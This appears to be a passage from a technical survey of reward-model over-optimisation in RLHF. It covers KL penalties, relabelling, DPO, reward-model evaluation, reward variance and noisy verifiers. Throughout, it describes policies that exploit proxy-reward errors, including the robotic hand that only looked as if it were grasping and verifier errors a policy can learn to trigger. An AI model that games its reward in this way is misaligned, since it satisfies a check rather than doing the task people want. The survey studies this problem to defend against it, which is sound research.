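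None of these experiments tests calibration. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's confidence, but only after the runs, to make the curves comparable. They expected rescaling to have almost no effect on RL.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its base, but at any given distance from the base, the true reward was the same with or without a penalty. Stopping the unpenalised run early would therefore have had the same effect.

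The proxy score, however, was higher at a given distance with a penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other RL experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also restrains each update, which slows the policy's drift even without the explicit penalty.

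If the penalty only stops training early, it can help a policy stay near the peak but cannot raise the peak, and the developer must know roughly where the peak is. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, a penalty strong enough to eliminate over-optimisation against a single reward model greatly reduced performance, as one would expect if it halted the policy well short of its best point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites Gao and colleagues' finding to explain why recent training recipes drop the penalty for rule-based rewards, and adds that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model.

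### A larger policy against the same proxy

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to the premise that a larger policy does not lift the cap, though it is one of the smallest. They optimised two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. As described earlier, the larger policy started at a higher reward and gained less. Both policies reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that the larger one did not find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same, and the larger policy moved a shorter distance from its base in the same number of training steps. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

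Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the closed-form optimum, in which RL reweights the outputs of the base policy. A larger policy may simply be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from before RL. The reward would then reweight a better set of outputs in much the same way, and its errors would do about as much damage as with a smaller policy.

This is good evidence for the premise as a claim about gain, within the range tested. That range is narrow, with only two sizes, which is too few to show a trend, and only a fivefold difference between them. Later results are more mixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the largest of four policies reached the highest peak but declined earliest when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

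KL divergence may also be a poor measure for comparing policies of different sizes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports RL runs in which, at similar divergences, a policy with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely, while policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not collapse. Capacity alone is an unlikely explanation, since the middle size did worst. The runs used an objective that rewards varied output, so they do not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, but they weaken the case for a general rule that policies of all sizes peak at the same KL.

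### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to the two kinds of error described earlier. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to random noise. They attribute β mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. On this account, β falls as the proxy gets larger because larger reward models score such outputs more accurately.

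A small constructed example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that errors on rare outputs can produce the same rise and fall in true reward. The proxy overrates some poor outputs that the base policy seldom produces. As optimisation grows stronger, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 because the policy shifts towards better outputs. It then falls to 0.40 as the overrated outputs come to dominate.

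The shape of the curve alone can't settle the question, because errors that depend on quality, which Kwa and colleagues examined, also make true reward rise and then fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports a more informative experiment, which keeps the policy among familiar outputs.

The 2025 paper describes a training method that steers the policy away from words that the source of the reward model's training data would hardly ever have produced. With this method, both the proxy reward and the gold reward rose steadily for proxies of three sizes. A KL penalty did not achieve this at larger distances. It limits how far the policy moves overall, but even a small move can lead to text unlike the reward model's training data, while a large one may not.

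### Relabelling as the policy moves

If unfamiliar outputs cause the decline, developers could collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up the k rounds gives

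R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Relabelling for k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the true reward at distance d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the reward at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. The loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to random noise would remain, because relabelling leaves α unchanged.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. Taken literally, it also implies that k rounds make the peak k times as high, so reward could grow without limit. That is hard to believe, since a policy that already answers well has less left to gain.

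In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested relabelling with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and trained a new proxy. After the first round, true reward fell below zero at divergences beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round restarted from the base policy. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but proxies trained only on the latest batch, which was no larger than the first, also improved greatly on the first round.

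For most methods, the improvement flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is the procedure the formula describes, worked worst. Policies that had over-optimised in one round rarely recovered in the next. Every round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps and could pass its peak, so this is not a clean test of the formula. But the result suggests that a better reward model cannot easily repair a policy damaged by an earlier reward model.

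### Similar curves without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same over-optimisation curves with DPO, the direct method described earlier, even though it uses no separate reward model. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and used GPT-4 to measure how often the resulting summaries beat those in the dataset.

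The win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Policies with a loose penalty often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and got worse over the rest of a single pass. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than they support the exact formula. *RePO* fits the same kind of curve to its own win rates, using the average reward margin instead of KL.

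DPO can over-optimise because the policy also serves as a reward model. Solving the closed-form optimum for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant, where β is the penalty coefficient. The constant cancels when two outputs are compared. Training fits this *implicit reward* to the recorded choices, which cover only a tiny fraction of possible outputs.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two recorded choices, one favouring the first answer over the second and the other favouring the second over the first. The DPO loss is lowest when these two answers have equal implicit rewards. If all three answers start out equally likely, a policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two meets this condition. A policy that gives nearly all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged, also meets it if the rest is split evenly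 between the first two.

Policy size mattered more here than in the experiment of Gao and colleagues. Under the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter policy moved much further from its base and over-optimised almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was more robust, and with IPO its performance hardly declined. Smaller models also relied more on simple features. Rafailov and colleagues found that summary length alone predicted the implicit reward much better for the smallest model than for the two larger ones. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the models exploited.

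In DPO, a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, so this result can't show that larger policies raise the cap set by a fixed reward. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models are less prone to overoptimization, which would explain the pattern at least as well as any benefit from policy capacity.

### How far the stand-in can represent people

A gold reward model differs from human judgement, and the differences could bias these curves. In the original experiment, the gold model and the proxies came from the same family, so they may share mistakes. If both score confident nonsense too highly, it will look like a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models could prevent their results from carrying over to people. The gold model may also be unreliable on the strange outputs that heavy optimisation produces, so the falling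 part of the curve is the least certain guide to human judgement.

The design also leaves out errors in the human labels themselves, which can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A policy trained on such labels could score well with the labellers and still fail at the task.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, replaced the stand-in with several human ratings of each item. They proved that, for gentle optimisation, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

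A√KL + B × KL

With d = √KL, this is the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings times the standard deviation of the human ratings. Optimizing against a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore raise human ratings by about 0.22 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.1 nats, before the correction from B.

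On summaries, translations and stories, Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using the correlation alone. These gains came from reweighting a fixed set of items. In a small DPO training run scored by a reward model, the gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence. Their method covers divergences up to 0.1 nats, a hundredth of the range that Gao and colleagues explored with best-of-n, so the human ratings cover only the early part of the rise in reward.

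## Whether accuracy and calibration tests predict what a reward model teaches

Training a policy until its true reward falls can reveal that a reward model is poor, but it takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore usually choose a reward model by its *static accuracy*, the share of pairs in a fixed test set that it ranks correctly. RewardBench, a widely used public test, has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The advice to improve and calibrate the reward first is hard to follow unless such tests predict whether a change to the reward model will help the policy.

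### What calibration means

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two outputs' reward model scores into a probability that the higher-scored output is better. The reward model is calibrated if the higher-scored output is better in 70% of the pairs given a probability of 70%, and likewise for every other probability.

To check this, researchers group comparisons by the size of the gap and count how often the reward model is right in each group. Here is an invented example with 30 comparisons:

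| Score gap | Implied probability | Comparisons | Ranked correctly | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 69% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 1.7 | 85% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 2.8 | 94% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

This reward model is overconfident in every row. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the mismatch, weighting each group m by its number of comparisons:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |actual share − implied probability|

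The mismatches are about 9, 15 and 14 percentage points, so the ECE is about 0.13. Halving every score would reduce the gaps to 0.4, 0.85 and 1.4, which imply 60%, 70% and 80%, and the ECE would drop to almost zero. Accuracy would stay at 70%, because no pair would change order. (With ten comparisons per row, chance alone could produce mismatches this large, so a real test needs far more.)

A reward model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. For example, a model that gives every output nearly the same score and picks the better of two outputs half the time is almost perfectly calibrated.

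### When calibration changes training

The closed-form optimum depends on the reward only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.2, accuracy rose from the base policy's 1% to 60%. Doubling the rewards would raise it to 99.6%. A developer who sets β by trial and error will correct for this kind of miscalibration without noticing.

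Best-of-n is even less sensitive to calibration. The usual calibration methods apply one increasing curve to all the scores, so the same output still scores highest. GRPO cancels a uniform stretch of the scores within each prompt, but not a nonlinear one. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the top score rises to 5, the advantages become −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39, so training now discourages the middle answer.

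GRPO can also remove the benefit of good calibration. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and four correct answers score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. These scores are rightly almost equal, but GRPO divides their differences from the mean by their tiny standard deviation, which gives advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. The policy therefore learns to prefer one colour over another about as strongly as it would learn to prefer right answers over wrong ones.

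*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, includes 102 prompts of this kind. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The reward model with the best overall score, 84.1, got 81.2 on this part, while the next two got about 90. Malik and colleagues describe this part as a test of calibration. It measures the relative size of gaps, so doubling every score would not change the result, and it tests the part of calibration that a uniform correction can't fix.

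The absolute size of the gaps matters once a developer adds rewards together. Suppose one answer is 1 point more helpful than another but 1.5 points less safe. The sum of the two rewards favours the safer answer by 0.5. If the helpfulness model doubles its gaps through overconfidence, the sum favours the less safe answer by 0.5, and even best-of-n will pick the wrong answer.

Miscalibration causes similar trouble when a developer filters comparisons by a threshold. Keeping only those with an implied probability of at least 80% would keep the last two rows of the table, where the reward model is right only 75% of the time. Calibration also matters when an algorithm compares rewards across prompts without rescaling them, because prompts with inflated reward gaps then have the largest effect on the shared parameters. It matters too when a method discounts uncertain scores, as in the earlier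 example, where shrinking each score according to its own noise changed the winner.

The most direct evidence on ECE comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served once as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. For each pairing, they measured how much optimising the proxy improved the true reward, as a fraction of the improvement from optimising the true reward directly. ECE correlated only weakly with this fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. For accuracy on the same responses, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.67.

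This is a fair warning against choosing a single reward model by its ECE, but the experiment tested calibration where it should matter least. Best-of-n does not depend on the reward's scale, the PPO runs had no KL penalty to weigh against the reward, and Wen and colleagues did not add rewards together. Flipped labels may also have distorted the ECE. A reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped will tend to give the preferred output a probability of at most about 85%, even for obvious pairs, so it can look badly calibrated while ranking outputs well. Wen and colleagues did not train two policies against the same reward model, one before and one after recalibration, which would directly test the advice to calibrate.

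### Benchmark scores and results after training

Static accuracy has been a better predictor than ECE, but an inconsistent one. Using RewardBench's own prompts and responses, Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the gain kept under best-of-n, and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. In the simple model of independent normal noise described earlier, accuracy determines what share of a high proxy score reflects true reward. That share is half at 75% accuracy and three quarters at 83%. Some measured results departed clearly from this curve. With one stand-in for the true reward, hardly any proxy led to a decline, while with another nearly all of them did.

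The correlation was also much weaker when the reward models differed in training data than when they differed in size. Different training data is the harder and more realistic case, because public reward models are usually trained on different datasets.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to judge the policies that different reward models produced. They used each of nine highly rated reward models to build training data for the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top choice became the preferred response, and another of random rank became the rejected one. People then compared the nine DPO-trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and cast 12,190 votes.

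Accuracy on earlier human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by the types of prompt it handled worst, which may mean that training exploits weak spots. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The search also covered many metrics, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a high correlation by chance. The reward models only had to rank responses, so their calibration could not affect the training data.

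Judged by the same votes, the choice of reward model made a difference roughly comparable to a ninefold increase in policy size. The untuned 8-billion-parameter policy had an Arena score of 1178, and the untuned 70-billion-parameter model from the same family had 1228. Training the smaller policy with the best reward model raised its score to 1216, closing about three quarters of the gap. That reward model had 70 billion parameters, but its 8-billion-parameter version raised the score to 1209. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, including the largest, which had 340 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because each score is uncertain by about 10 points and the larger policy would presumably gain from training too.

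RewardBench's poor results seem to come more from its test pairs than from its use of accuracy as a measure. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried 16 ways of building a mathematics test for 14 public reward models. They compared the scores with a measure of over-optimisation based on the gap between the proxy and true reward curves under best-of-n sampling. The true reward was whether the answer was correct.

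RewardBench's mathematics section pairs human-written solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Accuracy on these pairs explained 3% of the variation in over-optimisation. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written versions of the same solutions, so a reward model could score well by favouring short answers. When Kim and colleagues used machine-written correct solutions and wrong ones from various models, accuracy explained 82% of the variation. With three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, all from various models, it explained 94%.

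The test that best predicted over-optimisation explained about 90% of the variation in it but 74% of the variation in results after PPO, where another test explained 83%. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because everyone agrees on the answers.

### The accuracy paradox

In a few experiments, greater reward model accuracy seems to harm the policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers in a dataset called QA-Feedback. They saved each reward model at many points during its training and used PPO to tune three sizes of T5, an older language model, against the saved versions. The best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. In later experiments with language models as judges, some less accurate checkpoints also trained better policies.

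The study is a weak basis for a general rule. All its reward models used Longformer, a small model designed for long texts, and the most accurate ones were right only 69% to 77% of the time, depending on the task. The three other reward models that scored the final policies were hardly more accurate, at 70% to 78%, so a policy with higher scores may not have written better answers.

Chance could also produce much of the pattern. If results vary from run to run, the best run will usually come from one of the many moderately accurate checkpoints, and seldom from the single most accurate one. Accuracy also varied with how long the reward model was trained, and training length affects how far apart its scores are. On relevance and completeness, the best reward models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones, but on factuality they gave less varied scores.

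### Nearly equal scores make learning slow

The spread of scores matters because policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO learn from differences in reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a limit on how fast this learning can go. Their *reward variance* is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs for a prompt. Averaged over the training prompts, call it V. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

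V^(−1/3)

If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for the true reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the ranking. The proof shows that the gradient shrinks with the variance and can't recover quickly, because a low variance also makes the higher derivatives small.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be a slow teacher. In this invented case, the base policy has four possible outputs:

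| Output | Base probability | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 33% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 33% | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| C | 33% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| D | 1% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly but uses almost its whole range to separate the rare output D from the rest. The less accurate model puts B and C in the wrong order. If each output has its own adjustable parameter, the true reward initially rises at the rate

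Σ π(y)² × (true reward − its average) × (proxy reward − its average)

This comes to 0.00095 for the accurate model and 0.0175 for the less accurate one, about 18 times as fast. Their reward variances are 0.010 and 0.109, respectively. Both models rank A first, so given enough time both would lead to the same policy.

GRPO would remove most of this difference. About 85% of groups of 16 would contain no D, and in those groups, dividing by the standard deviation would scale the scores up to the usual size. It would also amplify any noise in the scores by the same factor, so the problem could return as a noisy training signal.

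Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using RLOO, an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. A large public reward model served as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from other models, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They first put all the rewards on a common scale.

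The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, yet it led to much slower improvement than proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the other models' outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, which was the best predictor. For the first two passes or so, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward.

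These correlations rest on six rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to teach the policy, so the negative correlation for accuracy is partly a result of the design. They also describe an early stage of training. In longer runs, true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Low variance therefore mainly slows learning, while inaccuracy limits how high true reward can rise. The finding is consistent with the premise that reward errors cap the gain, but it shows how a short trial run could lead a developer to pick the worse reward model.

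### Which errors do the damage

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, identifies which errors change the course of training. An output that scores below the policy's current average generally loses probability, so an error in its score usually does no harm as long as the score stays below that average. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because the size of each output's contribution to training depends on its probability.

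Training length explains why rare, overrated outputs can be harmless in that second result but ruined the policy in the earlier examples. In the proof, errors on an output don't matter if the output's probability is below a threshold. This threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

Some reward model errors help training. Suppose a mediocre output has a probability of 10% and scores 0.5 above average, while an excellent one has a probability of 0.1% and scores 1 above average. When each output has its own parameter, the push towards an output is its probability times its advantage (its score above average), so the push towards the mediocre output is 50 times as strong. The policy can concentrate on that output for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gave it a low score, the policy would move directly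 towards the excellent one.

Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to satisfy two formatting instructions at once. When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could lead it to learn both. In other cases partial credit worked better, so the starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward is better.

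They also used the theory to adjust the accuracy test, no longer counting any mistake in which all the worse outputs scored below the policy's average. Across four policies and 13 reward models, the adjusted score usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

Errors among the best outputs appear to matter most in longer training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed a proxy that gives out the same set of scores as the true reward but assigns some of them to the wrong outputs. Rank the base policy's outputs by true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the base policy averages 0.5. If u is the proxy score and g(u) the true reward of outputs with that score, the optimal policy's average true reward is

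∫ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

The exponential gives high-scoring outputs nearly all of the policy's probability. At β = 0.1, which corresponds to a divergence of about 1.3 nats, the top tenth of outputs receives 63% of it and the bottom half 0.7%.

One faulty proxy ranks the bottom half of outputs in reverse order, and another does the same to the top half. Both are right on 75% of random pairs, so static accuracy does not distinguish them. At β = 0.1, a perfect reward would bring the policy's average to 0.900. The proxy with errors at the bottom brings it to 0.898, but the one with errors at the top brings it to only 0.595. As β shrinks further, the first policy's average approaches 1, while the second's, which peaked at about 0.63 near β = 0.2, falls back to its starting value of 0.5.

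Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks for each response. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing pairs of responses and adding criteria that distinguished them. The responses in a pair were either good or great, depending on which model had written them. An 8-billion-parameter policy then trained with GRPO on each version of the rubrics.

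On medical questions, the policy trained on the initial rubrics beat a stronger reference model 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good responses raised this to 22.4%, one pair of great responses to 26.5%, and four pairs of great responses to 31.4%. When the great responses came from a more diverse set of models, the figure was 34.4%. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse quickly, while those trained on the best rubrics declined much later.

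The refined rubrics were also better at ranking strong responses. Refinement with four pairs of great responses raised accuracy on these from 40.3% to 49.2%, while accuracy on weaker responses rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. (Ties counted as errors, so 40% is not worse than guessing.) However, accuracy on strong responses doesn't fully explain how well a policy trains, because the rubrics from diverse responses trained the best policy with a slightly lower accuracy of 47.9%. GPT-4.1 also judged the policies, which could favour those trained on its own criteria, but scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts.

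Wen and colleagues had found a related pattern, in which a reward model's accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared high-ranked responses with middling ones. For best-of-n, which they thought optimises less aggressively, comparing middling responses with poor ones predicted results better.

### What to measure

Reward quality should therefore primarily mean accurate ranking among the outputs that training will make common. A useful test has several responses per prompt, includes responses better than the policy's current average, and avoids cues, such as length, that give away the better response. It can include other models' outputs, since Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using only the policy's own, and the rank of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for individual users'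 preferences, reports that its results agree more closely with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do.

The variance of a reward model's scores on the policy's own outputs is also worth measuring because it helps predict how fast training will go, though it predicts quality poorly if the reward model is inaccurate. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most for every policy. But that model was inaccurate, and training against it did not produce the largest gain in true reward. ECE is worth measuring when the training method adds rewards together, applies thresholds to them or compares them across prompts.

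A more direct check is to run best-of-n with trusted labels and see where the true reward stops rising. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 scored answers to do this for one reward model, but the answers can be reused to test other reward models with the same policy.

All of these measurements can change when the policy does. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the best of the four reward models differed from policy to policy. Malik and colleagues found that PPO could give much worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. A developer who tunes the reward for a small policy and then switches to a larger one will have to test the reward again.

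## Experiments with verifiers that make mistakes

In mathematics and programming, researchers can check the answers, so they can study reward errors without a stand-in for human judgement. They train a policy with a correct verifier, then corrupt the verifier by a known amount and train the same policy again. They score both policies with the correct verifier to measure how much the errors reduced the true reward.

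*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. It uses a distinction from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as format. A policy may learn to trigger systematic errors, but it can't learn to trigger random ones. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

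### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier passes wrong answers at a false positive rate FPR and fails right answers at a false negative rate FNR. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is the Youden index:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often.

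If a verifier has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2, so the difference, J, is 0.5. In GRPO, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a policy that is right 25% of the time, a perfect verifier gives a standard deviation of 0.43 and a gap of 2.31. The faulty verifier passes 32.5% of the answers, which gives a standard deviation of 0.47 and an average gap of 1.07. This is 46% of the gap with a perfect verifier, slightly less than J, because the errors also increase the standard deviation.

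Rad and colleagues turned this into an equation for p, the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Because the other factors are all positive, the policy improves until it is always right if J is above 0, and gets worse until it is always wrong if J is below 0. If J is 0, the rewards give it nothing to learn from. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to write Python programs, accuracy on held-out problems rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as predicted.

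In this theory, random errors with J above 0 slow training but don't reduce final accuracy. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, but the delay grows as the policy nears perfect accuracy. With a perfect verifier, the rewards become nearly identical as the policy improves, and dividing by their shrinking standard deviation keeps the signal strong. False negatives stop the standard deviation from shrinking, so the signal weakens. For the example above, the equation implies that a policy starting at 25% accuracy needs 2.3 times as many steps to reach 90% as it would with a perfect verifier, and 4.8 times as many to reach 99%.

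The standard deviation also explains why two verifiers with the same J can differ. When most answers are wrong, false positives reward many of them, which makes the real signal harder to detect. Suppose J is 0.3 and the policy is right 15% of the time. With 10% false positives and 60% false negatives, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is 0.85. Swapping the two rates reduces it to 0.63. The experiments of Rad and colleagues fit this pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

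### When a delay becomes a lower level

Those scores come from runs of fixed length, so longer training might have closed the gap.

Under a KL penalty, longer training can't make up for random verifier errors. With random errors, the average reward of an answer is FPR + J × (true reward). The constant FPR doesn't change the optimum, so the errors have the same effect as multiplying the true reward by J. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, where a perfect verifier raised accuracy from 1% to 60%, a verifier with J = 0.5 would raise it to only 11%. Halving β would restore the original optimum, but it would also weaken the restraint on any systematic errors. GRPO's rescaling changes these numbers, but the level at which training settles still depends on J.

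Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why published results on random noise seem to conflict. They review work by El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs also lacked clipping, which usually limits how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the noise did not cause the whole loss.

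### How much random error policies tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a KL penalty. For a random share of questions, they reversed every reward, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training failed.

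The theory explains the failure at 50% but not the speed of learning at 40%. J = 0.2 should make learning about five times slower, yet the runs had levelled off within 150 steps. Lv and colleagues suggest that answers with a wrong result often contain sound reasoning, which is still worth rewarding. To test this, they rewarded the policy only for using common reasoning phrases, without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the answers grew too long to finish.

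This makes the tolerance of noise less impressive. Most of the rise from 5% apparently required no information about which answers were right, and checking the answers raised the peak by only 5.6 points. The 3.8 points lost to noise are a large share of that gain.

Random errors also did little harm in programming if they affected a whole group of answers together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and rewarded it for the share of three tests that each program passed. With some probability, they reversed the test results of all 16 answers to a prompt. With clean rewards, the policy averaged 0.890 late in training. Reversals at 20% lowered the score by less than 1 point and at 30% by about 2 points, while at 40% the best score fell by 8 points. These estimates are rough, and at 20% the data are compatible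 with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Errors in single answers were more harmful than errors that affected whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, reversing all of an answer's results lowered it to 0.864, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.854. A second model also did worse with single-answer errors than with group errors, but most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

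The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests why. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is right. With a perfect verifier, its advantage is +3.87. If all the rewards in a group are reversed one time in ten, the advantage becomes −3.87 in those cases, and the average is 80% of the clean value. If each reward instead flips independently with the same probability, one or two wrong answers typically get a reward as well, which reduces the right answer's average advantage to about 2.28, or 59% of the clean value. J is 0.8 in both cases, so J alone doesn't determine how much signal remains, even when the errors are random.

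### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

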